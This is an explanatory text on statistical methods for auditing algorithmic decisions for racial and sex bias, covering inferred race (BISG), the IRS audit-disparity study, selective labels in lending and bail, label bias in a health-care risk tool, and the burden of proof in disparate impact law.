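When race is not recorded, an auditor can estimate it from other information about each person. The best-known method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census figures. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, used BISG in a car-loan case against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million.

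The method uses Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability when new evidence arrives:

*P(Black | surname, place) = P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black) ÷ the sum of the same product for every group*

Take an invented applicant in a country where 12 per cent of people are Black. The applicant's surname is five times as common among Black people as among everyone else. A Black person is also twice as likely as anyone else to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. A later version of the method adds first names, and this applicant's is three times as common among Black people. Each piece of evidence multiplies the weight for "Black" by its ratio:

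| Evidence so far | Weight for Black | Weight for everyone else | Probability of being Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Surname | 0.60 | 0.88 | 41% |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 1.20 | 0.88 | 58% |
| Surname, neighbourhood and first name | 3.60 | 0.88 | 80% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. That assumption is not quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

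### How errors change the verdict

Auditors often turn these probabilities into labels, for example by treating anyone above 80 per cent as Black and leaving out people whose race is too uncertain. Some of the labels will be wrong. Suppose the true selection rates are 60 per cent for white applicants and 45 per cent for Black applicants, and a fifth of the people with each label belong to the other group. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the measured rates are:

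*labelled white: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%*

*labelled Black: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%*

The true ratio is 0.75, but the measured ratio is 48/57 = 0.84, so an employer that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. But an auditor who knows the error rates can correct the measured gap. Mixing the groups in this way shrinks the gap to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its true size, so dividing the measured gap of 9 points by 0.6 gives the true gap of 15 points.

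This correction fails when the errors are related to selection. Such errors can exaggerate or hide a disparity. Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. The richer one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. An auditor knows only the applicants' addresses, and so labels everyone in the richer neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poorer one as disadvantaged.

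Chen and colleagues also propose using the probabilities as weights instead of assigning labels. Each person in the richer neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of an advantaged applicant and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. The table compares the two methods for three lenders, of which only the first two are Chen and colleagues' examples.

| Whom the lender approves | True gap, in points | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
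|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| In the richer neighbourhood, 70% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged applicants; in the poorer one, 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| In both neighbourhoods, 80% of advantaged and 50% of disadvantaged applicants | 30 | 12 | 5 |

With the first lender, the labels give the wrong answer because they count the 30 disadvantaged people in the richer neighbourhood, who all get loans, as advantaged, and the 30 advantaged people in the poorer one, who are all refused, as disadvantaged. The weights give the right answer because this lender treats everyone in the same neighbourhood alike.

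The third lender treats neighbours of different races differently, but the weighted estimate misses most of the disparity. The true impact ratio is 50/80 = 0.63, while the weighted estimate is 0.93. To trust that estimate, an auditor has to assume that people with the same address fare equally well whatever their race, which may be what the auditor wants to find out.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. The public data omitted names, so they inferred race only from the racial make-up of each census tract. Labels overstated the gap between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weights understated it. The size of the error also depended heavily on the threshold for assigning a label. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants with no label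 from 6.5 to 63 per cent.

An auditor who knows every input the program uses can avoid this problem by estimating race from those inputs, with or without other information. People with identical inputs always get the same decision, so race cannot make a further difference among them. The weighted estimate will therefore be right in large samples if the estimated probabilities of race are right.

### Bounds without assumptions

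Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor who has one set of records showing each applicant's address and decision, and another showing the racial make-up of each area. They prove that, without assumptions about how race and decisions are related, the auditor cannot determine the gap between groups from these records unless address perfectly predicts either race or the decision. Otherwise, even unlimited data would leave a range of possible gaps.

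Suppose that 100 people in one area apply for loans, that 40 of them are Black, and that the lender approves 60. All 40 Black applicants could be among the approved, or none of them could. In general:

*the lowest possible number of approved Black applicants = approved + Black − all applicants, or zero if that is negative*

*the highest possible number = approved or Black, whichever is smaller*

In a second area, 95 of the 100 applicants are Black and the lender again approves 60. Between 55 and 60 of the approved applicants must be Black, so the approval rate for Black applicants is between 58 and 63 per cent. The range is much narrower because address is a better guide to race there.

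To get a range for the whole lender, the auditor adds up the lowest numbers and then the highest. Between 55 and 100 of the 135 Black applicants got loans, or 41 to 74 per cent. At the low end, their approval rate is 59 percentage points below that of the other applicants, and at the high end it is 43 points above.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. Every range included the true gap, but also zero. Using income as well as county barely narrowed the range.

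Kallus and colleagues had more success with a program that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Certain genes are strongly related to both race and the right dose, so these genes predicted race and the program's recommendations well. Using them, the researchers could show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the program was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. They still could not tell whether the program served Black or white patients better.

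### The study of American tax audits

The largest application of these ideas concerns how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, chooses whose tax returns to audit, or examine. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. It also uses 71,878 audits from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had assigned at random for research.

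They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. All three were available for 73 per cent of returns, and for the rest they used whichever were available. They estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first was the weighted method, and the second was to fit a straight line that predicts the chance of an audit from the probability of being Black, then compare its predictions at probabilities of 1 and 0.

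Write *B* = 1 for a Black taxpayer, *Y* = 1 for a taxpayer whom the IRS audited, and *b* for the estimated probability of being Black. If the probabilities are accurate, then in large samples:

*weighted gap = true gap − average Cov(Y, B | b) ÷ Var(B)*

*straight-line gap = true gap + average Cov(Y, b | B) ÷ Var(b)*

Cov (covariance) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and Var (variance) measures how much a quantity varies. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same *b*. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher *b* more often. This could happen because Black Americans with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes. If both covariances are positive, the weighted gap is too small and the straight-line gap is too large, so the true gap lies between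 them.

Elzayn and colleagues checked this with voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to these records and found both covariances positive. The finding held when they reweighted the matched taxpayers to resemble the whole country, and records from six other states gave similar results. The estimated gap also changed little when they used only addresses to infer race, left out people with missing information, or studied four other tax years.

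The weighted method gave estimated IRS audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line method gave a gap of 1.34 points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers were between 2.9 and 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

The method of Kallus and colleagues could not even have shown which group the IRS audited more. The IRS audits only about one return in 200, so in most areas it is possible that all or none of the people it audited were Black. The narrower range depends on the signs of the two covariances, and therefore on how well the matched voters represent other taxpayers.

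### What caused the gap

Most of the gap in audit rates came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes that is larger for those with children. The IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in Elzayn and colleagues' main breakdown. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to be audited.

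A program that did not use race selected about three-quarters of the claimants whom the IRS audited, so deliberate differences in treatment probably don't explain why the IRS audited Black claimants more often. It also audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

To look for the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of selecting claimants, using the random audits, which, like the random checks in Sweden, included people nobody suspected. Each simulated rule selected the same share of claimants as the IRS did, about 1.45 per cent:

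| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total of unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

So the gap depended largely on what the IRS was looking for. Its main program for these audits aimed to find people who claimed too much in credits, usually by claiming a child who did not meet the rules. That error was more common among Black claimants. The largest amounts of unreported tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

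Prediction errors probably contributed too, since the gap was wider when the simulation used predicted overclaims than when it used actual ones. One possible reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lacked the father's details when the taxpayer was Black.

The IRS keeps the details of its selection program confidential, so the simulation closely imitates the program but does not test it directly. Changing the program's aim would also be expensive, because an audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate, however, that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost.

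### What the IRS did next

In May 2023, four months after the study was first released, Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial research supported the main finding. He said the IRS used inferred race only to analyse past audits and would never use it to choose whom to audit. In a second letter in September, the IRS (2023) promised far fewer postal audits of people claiming refundable credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was piloting two new selection methods.

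*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, found that the IRS regularly reviewed its selection program without fully considering whether the data and assumptions could introduce bias. Some risk scores differed by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations, but they were still open in January 2025.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) confirmed that the IRS had sharply reduced audits of people claiming the credit and had introduced a new scoring model. But TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS planned to compare future results with the gaps found in earlier studies and agreed to define measures of success.

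### European rules on sensitive data

European law treats race and ethnic origin as *special categories* of personal data and generally forbids organisations to process them without a specific legal ground. Sex is not a special category, so organisations can record it under the ordinary data protection rules. Companies therefore face an additional legal obstacle when they test for racial bias rather than sex bias.

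The European Union eased this restriction in 2026 by amending the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from a professional association for privacy specialists. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data, as an exception, when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists several conditions:

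- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- Technical limits restrict any re-use of the data.
- The organisation protects the data with state-of-the-art security.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article also extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool. Europe's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January to keep the strict test of necessity, according to the National Law Review.

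Article 4a lets organisations use the data but does not make anyone supply it, so refusals will remain a problem. The duty to delete the data may also make findings harder to check, because a later auditor could not recalculate the rates from the original records. The separate obligations for many high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

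### Counting groups without identifying people

An auditor who needs only each group's selection rate does not have to know which group any individual belongs to. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses *quantification*, methods for estimating what share of a set of people belongs to a group without reliably identifying its members.

The simplest version starts with a classifier, a program that guesses sex from, say, first names. The auditor tests it on a separate set of people whose sex is known. Suppose it labels 80 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men as women. If *s* is the true share of women in some other set of people, the share it labels as women there will be:

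*labelled share = 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s)*

A lender has approved 500 applicants and refused 500. It runs the classifier itself and gives the auditor only the totals, which show that 38 per cent of the approved applicants and 52 per cent of the refused ones were labelled as women. Solving the equation gives the true shares of women as 40 and 60 per cent, or 200 women approved and 300 refused. The approval rate is therefore 40 per cent for women and 60 per cent for men, and the impact ratio is 0.67. If the auditor had used the labels without correcting them, the ratio would have been 0.75.

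The auditor never sees a guess about any particular applicant, and the lender can delete the guesses after counting them. But the calculation assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates among approved applicants, refused applicants and the people in the test set. If the lender is more likely to approve women whose names are also common among men, the classifier will misclassify a larger share of the approved women as men, and the auditor will overstate the gap. Asking a small random sample of approved and refused applicants to state their sex would help check the assumption, if most of them answered.

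## When the true outcome is missing or mismeasured

A lender can't show that it treats reliable borrowers from both groups equally unless it knows which applicants would repay, but it learns this only for the people it approves. Even outcome data for everyone would not be enough if it recorded the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes.

### Loans that nobody made

Researchers speak of *selective labels* when a decision determines whose label anyone gets to see. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender approves 60 from the first group and 30 from the second, and 54 and 27 of them repay. In both groups, 90 per cent of approved applicants repay, so the lender satisfies predictive parity. Equalized odds requires, among other things, that the lender approve the same share of good borrowers in each group:

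*share of good borrowers approved = approved applicants who repaid ÷ (approved applicants who repaid + refused applicants who would have repaid)*

Nobody knows the last number. It could be anything from zero to the number of people refused.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, and repaid | 54 | 27 |
| Refused | 40 | 70 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 0 to 40 | 0 to 70 |
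| Share of good borrowers approved | 57% to 100% | 28% to 100% |

The lender may have approved every good borrower in both groups, or every good borrower in the first group and only 28 per cent of those in the second. The records are consistent with both possibilities, so they cannot show whether the lender treated the groups equally. Ten times as many applicants would give the same ranges, because the number of missing labels would grow in proportion.

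*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing label. A patient who was never tested for a disease either has it or does not, so a later test could still supply the label. If a loan was never made, there was no repayment to observe, so "would have repaid" describes a hypothetical event. Selective labels of both kinds are common. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and tax audits.

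### Filling in the missing labels

Lenders have long used *reject inference* to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions. In a simple one, the lender trains a model on the applicants it approved and uses it to predict repayment for those it refused. This works if refused applicants would repay as often as approved applicants with the same records. But a loan officer may have refused some applicants because their payslips looked suspicious, and recorded only the income printed on them. The model would then overestimate how likely those applicants were to repay.

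An auditor can instead state an assumption and calculate what follows. If refused applicants would repay no more often than approved ones, at most 36 of the 40 refused in the first group and 63 of the 70 refused in the second would have repaid. The lower limits on the share of good borrowers approved then rise only to 60 and 30 per cent. Under the stronger assumption that between 40 and 70 per cent of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the lender approved 66 to 77 per cent of good borrowers in the first group and 36 to 49 per cent in the second. These ranges no longer overlap, so the treatment was unequal if the assumption is true.

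The auditor can also work out what must be true if the lender treats good borrowers equally. In this example, the second group's refused applicants would have to include half as many good borrowers as the first group's. If 20 of the 40 refused in the first group would have repaid, only 10 of the 70 refused in the second could have. A critic and the lender can then argue about whether repayment rates of 50 and 14 per cent among refused applicants are plausible.

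*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) studies how much such assumptions can change a conclusion about fairness. It warns that a guarantee of fairness among selected people may not hold for everyone a model will assess, especially if past selection was biased.

Approving some applicants at random requires no such assumption. Suppose the lender also lends to 20 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group, and 10 repay in the first group and 8 in the second. It can then estimate that 20 of the 40 refused applicants in the first group and 28 of the 70 in the second would have repaid, so its normal rule approves about 73 per cent of good borrowers in the first group and 49 per cent in the second. The estimates are rough because the samples are small, and expensive because 22 of the 40 extra borrowers defaulted. A default also harms the borrower, who might have been better off without the loan.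 *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that experiments like this raise ethical concerns and that organisations rarely run them.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Courts can't easily release defendants at random to see who commits another crime. But many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. If the judges all see similar defendants, researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to learn whether some defendants whom strict judges would have detained commit another crime after release.

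Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants, and 26, 29 and 32 per cent of the people they release break the rules. The rule-breaking rate rises by three points for every ten-point increase in the release rate. Extending this trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 35 per cent for all defendants.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this method on 595,186 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013, which the courts had assigned to 268 judges. The label was pretrial misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was rearrested. They trained a risk model on the released defendants, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender, and set its cut-off so that it recommended release for 73 per cent of defendants, the same share that judges had released.

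For each race, they extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate two shares of defendants: those who would commit misconduct if released, and those the model would release who would then commit misconduct. Dividing the second share by the first gives the model's release rate among people who would commit misconduct.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
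| Would commit misconduct, and the model recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |

Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant. Weighted by the number of defendants in each category, the two gaps average 7.9 percentage points, which is how much more often the model recommended release for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The raw gap was 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct explained only about a quarter of it. A simpler model produced a similar gap of 6.7 points.

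Someone concerned mainly about needless detention might find these results fairly reassuring, since the clear disparity was among people who would commit misconduct. Arnold and colleagues instead conclude that a test limited to defendants who would behave well can miss discrimination against the rest.

They also calculated the gap from the released defendants alone, ignoring the missing labels. The result was only 1.2 points lower, so the missing labels made little difference here. They may matter more elsewhere. New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, but a lender that approves 30 per cent of a group has no labels for the rest.

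The method assumes that cases are assigned almost at random and that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. It also relies on an assumption about the shape of the line beyond the most lenient judges, because none released everyone, though some released 85 per cent or more.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the same cases to find out how a model that ignores race produces such a gap. For a model that adds up weighted inputs:

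*gap in risk scores = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …*

Here *β* is the weight on an input, and *Γ* is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If a past felony conviction adds five points to the score, and such convictions are ten percentage points more common among Black defendants than among white defendants who pose the same risk, the input adds half a point to the gap. Nearly all the inputs widened the gap, and the total was 2.5 points.

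The economists removed the gap by subtracting *Γ* from each input for Black defendants. The new model's average squared error was 12.1 per cent lower than the original's. The improvement came from correcting for the missing labels, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5 per cent, so removing the gap reduced accuracy only slightly. But subtracting *Γ* requires the model to use race, and Arnold and colleagues warn that this could expose its users to claims of disparate treatment.

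### Labels that record the wrong thing

The economists in the New York study counted rearrest as one form of misconduct. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, two defendants with the same recorded misconduct may have behaved differently. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol.

*Label bias* is a systematic difference between the recorded label and what it is meant to measure. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite evidence that the concentration of police in certain areas of Seattle led to more arrests of Black people who delivered drugs than of white people who did. Label bias is also an issue in the dispute over COMPAS, which *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls unbiased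 as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending.

Past human judgements are another common label. Coston (2026) recalls in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that St George's Medical School had to withdraw an admissions program that had learned from earlier admissions decisions and screened out women and racial minorities. The British welfare department wanted to predict fraud, but its label covered any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes.

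A model can pass every test of its error rates against such a label and still be unfair. Suppose an employer tests a hiring tool on 100 men and 100 women it already employs. Half of each group do the job well. Their supervisors recognise all 50 capable men but only 30 of the 50 capable women, and the tool predicts the supervisors' ratings perfectly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job well | 50 | 50 |
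| Have a good rating | 50 | 30 |
| The tool recommends | 50 | 30 |
| Share of well-rated people the tool recommends | 100% | 100% |
| Share of poorly rated people the tool recommends | 0% | 0% |
| Share of recommended people with a good rating | 100% | 100% |
| Share of capable people the tool recommends | 100% | 60% |

The tool satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity when measured against the ratings. It can satisfy both despite the different base rates because it predicts the ratings perfectly. But it misses 40 per cent of the capable women and none of the capable men when measured against ability. Only the last row shows this difference, and the employer cannot calculate that row from the ratings.

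The impact ratio for women is 0.6, so a comparison of selection rates would indicate possible bias. But the employer could answer that the tool only reflects performance, and cite the ratings as proof.

In a simulation of lending with biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that making a model satisfy fairness criteria that use those labels did not make it fair. Requiring equal approval rates did make it fair, but only because of how the simulation distorted the labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a "biased ruler effect" in programs that outline objects in images. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels for one group, the measured gap between groups was sometimes smaller than the true gap and sometimes larger. A developer who tried to close the measured gap could therefore widen the true one.

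Giving a model more data about each person can make the problem worse. Consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Because the police there catch a larger share of offenders, that person has probably committed fewer crimes. But living there also makes another arrest more likely, so a model trained on arrests will give that person the higher score. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

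Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in general that it is better to leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is positively related to the label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying this rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome. Their records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county showed only rearrests, so they had to simulate who went on to offend.

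### Cost as a measure of illness

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs will get extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. They had the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, and the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their doctor decided whether to enrol them.

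The tool did not use race. But among patients at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

The software predicted how much a patient would cost the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with actual costs would have found them well calibrated. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. The scores therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though they predicted cost accurately.

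The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk patients |
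|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training method the same, reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

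A count of illnesses is also an imperfect label, because it includes only the illnesses a doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that people with poor access to care often go undiagnosed. If that was true of the Black patients here, the count would understate the disparity. The laboratory results are useful partly because they depend less on a doctor's judgement.

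### Checking the label

The hospital study worked because the researchers could compare the first label with a better one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, published in 2026, argues that cost would have passed conventional checks because it reliably measures how much care people use, even though it was a mistake to treat that as how much care they need.

Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such mistakes earlier. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested one method on the same health data. The method identified the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available, but it can only choose among labels already collected.

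Coston proposes a test for cases where nobody can observe the true outcome. The auditor names one or more acceptable labels, such as students' grades or employment after graduation, and something the model should not be predicting, such as race. The model passes only if the data show that it predicts every acceptable label better than it predicts race. Like an equivalence test, this test assumes the model fails until the data show otherwise, so a failure may only mean that there was too little evidence. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race.

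The test could still miss the bias in the hiring example. The tool predicts ratings perfectly and sex only slightly better than a coin toss, so the tool would pass if the auditor accepted the ratings as a reasonable label. Coston presents the test as one check among several.

Similar problems persist in public programmes. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms*, also from 2026, examined the rules that American states use to identify medically frail adults in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The rules missed most adults with functional disabilities, and the gaps were larger for Black, American Indian and rural enrollees. Proposed remedies include wider diagnostic criteria, more sharing of health records, and no longer requiring a doctor's certificate. These changes would make the result depend less on how much care a person had already received.

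### Comparing the people who succeed

Gary Becker's *outcome test* compares success rates only among the people selected, so it seems to avoid the problem of missing labels. But the test can indicate discrimination where there is none, as the example of borrowers with 95 and 99 per cent chances of repaying showed, and it can also miss discrimination.

The lender whose approved applicants repaid 90 per cent of the time in both groups could still have held the second group to a higher standard. Suppose that 40 of the 60 people it approved in the first group had a 95 per cent chance of repaying and the other 20 had an 80 per cent chance. On average, 38 + 16 = 54 would repay. All 30 people it approved in the second group had a 90 per cent chance, so 27 would repay on average. The outcome test would show no difference between the groups, even though the lender also refused 20 people in the second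 group who had an 85 per cent chance, higher than that of 20 people it approved in the first.

Both errors arise because the averages include people far from the cut-off, a problem called *infra-marginality*. A lender can instead check whether its scores are calibrated, but outsiders usually see only who got a loan. They can use a *threshold test*, which combines repayment records with other facts about the applicants to estimate the cut-off for each group. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that, unlike the simple outcome test, the threshold test requires a statistical model of how risk varies within each group.

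According to the same chapter, the cruder comparison has some value. If many people in one group are far from the cut-off, an auditor can ask why, and may find unfairness that began before anyone applied.

None of these comparisons is reliable if the label is biased. If supervisors underrate women, an outcome test will suggest that the employer favoured women in hiring, even if the men and women it hired were equally capable.

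### From scores to decisions

An accurate audit of a tool's scores can also miss disparities in the decisions people make with them. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80 per cent of both Black and white defendants. If judges accept 95 per cent of the release recommendations for white defendants and 80 per cent of those for Black defendants, and detain everyone else, they release 76 per cent of white defendants and 64 per cent of Black defendants. The impact ratio is 1 for the tool's recommendations but 0.84 for the judges' decisions. People can also correct a tool's bias. Arnold and colleagues cite several field studies of algorithms used alongside human decision-makers, which found mixed effects on both accuracy and racial disparities.

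Obermeyer and colleagues could measure both steps, because the hospital recorded whom it enrolled as well as how patients scored. They compared the actual enrolments, about 1.3 per cent of their records, with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

| How patients enter the programme | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| The hospital's actual enrolments | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores, at the actual enrolment rate for each score | 18.3% |
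| The same, but choosing those with the most predicted illnesses | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Most predicted illnesses, whatever the score | 29.2% |

If doctors had used their knowledge of patients to correct the scores, the first figure should have been well above the second. It was less than a percentage point higher, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the data are also compatible with no correction. Either way, changing the label would have done far more than relying on the doctors. The simulations leave out administrative reasons for enrolling or excluding people, so they do not isolate the doctors' judgement.

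The study shows who got into the programme but not how much it helped them. Measuring the benefit is harder, partly because a decision based on a prediction can change the predicted outcome. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower then defaults, the bank's records will make the prediction look accurate.

*Regression discontinuity* is a way to measure the effect of a decision by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off. Applicants who score 599 and 601 are similar, but with a cut-off of 600 only the second gets a loan. If people just above the cut-off are better off five years later than those just below it, the loan is probably the reason. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns that a narrow band of scores may contain too few people, while a wide one includes people who differ in other ways.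 The comparison also fails if the lender sometimes ignores the cut-off for reasons it does not record.

To compare the effects on two groups, an auditor would need enough people from each with scores near the cut-off. The result would apply only to borrowers in that range, and the lender might replace the program before the five years were over.

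## What the law requires to be shown, and what New York's audits showed

An applicant who sues over a hiring tool rarely has the employer's records, and the employer rarely knows how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The result of a case can therefore depend on which side has to supply the evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and several other attributes. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review, describes the steps of a disparate impact case:

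1. The applicant identifies a specific practice that is neutral on its face and shows that it has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by pointing to another practice that would meet the employer's needs without a significant effect on the group, and that the employer refused to adopt.

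Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a tool passes 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.7 and the difference is statistically significant (z is 3.03), so the applicants get past the first step. The employer could then meet the second step by validating the tool.

If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, and the tool had passed 10 of the men and 7 of the women, the ratio would be the same but z would be 0.96. The applicants would probably lose at the first step, so the employer would never have to justify the tool.

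The applicant also has to identify which practice caused the difference, which is difficult when a rejection depends on both a program's grade and a recruiter's reading of the application. Title VII allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice if the applicant shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. Age claims come under another statute with a looser rule that lets an employer defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

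### Showing that no better tool exists

An applicant needs only one *less discriminatory alternative* to win at the third step. To show that none exists, an employer would have to rule out every other way of choosing people. If its tool uses 20 inputs and the builder could leave out any combination of them, there are more than a million possible sets of inputs. The builder could also change the weights, the pass mark or the label, and the employer could replace the tool with a structured interview.

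Even a single alternative can be hard to judge. Suppose the employer hired all 170 people who passed, and 136 of them (80 per cent) did the job well. The applicants propose dropping a timed test from the tool. The new version would pass 95 men and 80 women, which would raise the impact ratio to 0.84. Of those 175 people, 155 also passed the original tool, and 126 of those 155 did the job well. The other 20 were not hired, so nobody knows how well they would have done it.

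*lowest possible success rate = 126 ÷ 175 = 72 per cent*

*highest possible success rate = (126 + 20) ÷ 175 = 83 per cent*

The alternative could therefore be better or worse for the employer than the current tool. The employer could hire some of the 20 to find out, but it has little reason to do so while defending a lawsuit.

Applicants who try many alternatives may also find one that looks fairer only by chance, so their expert should check it on fresh data. If they find none, a different search might still have found one.

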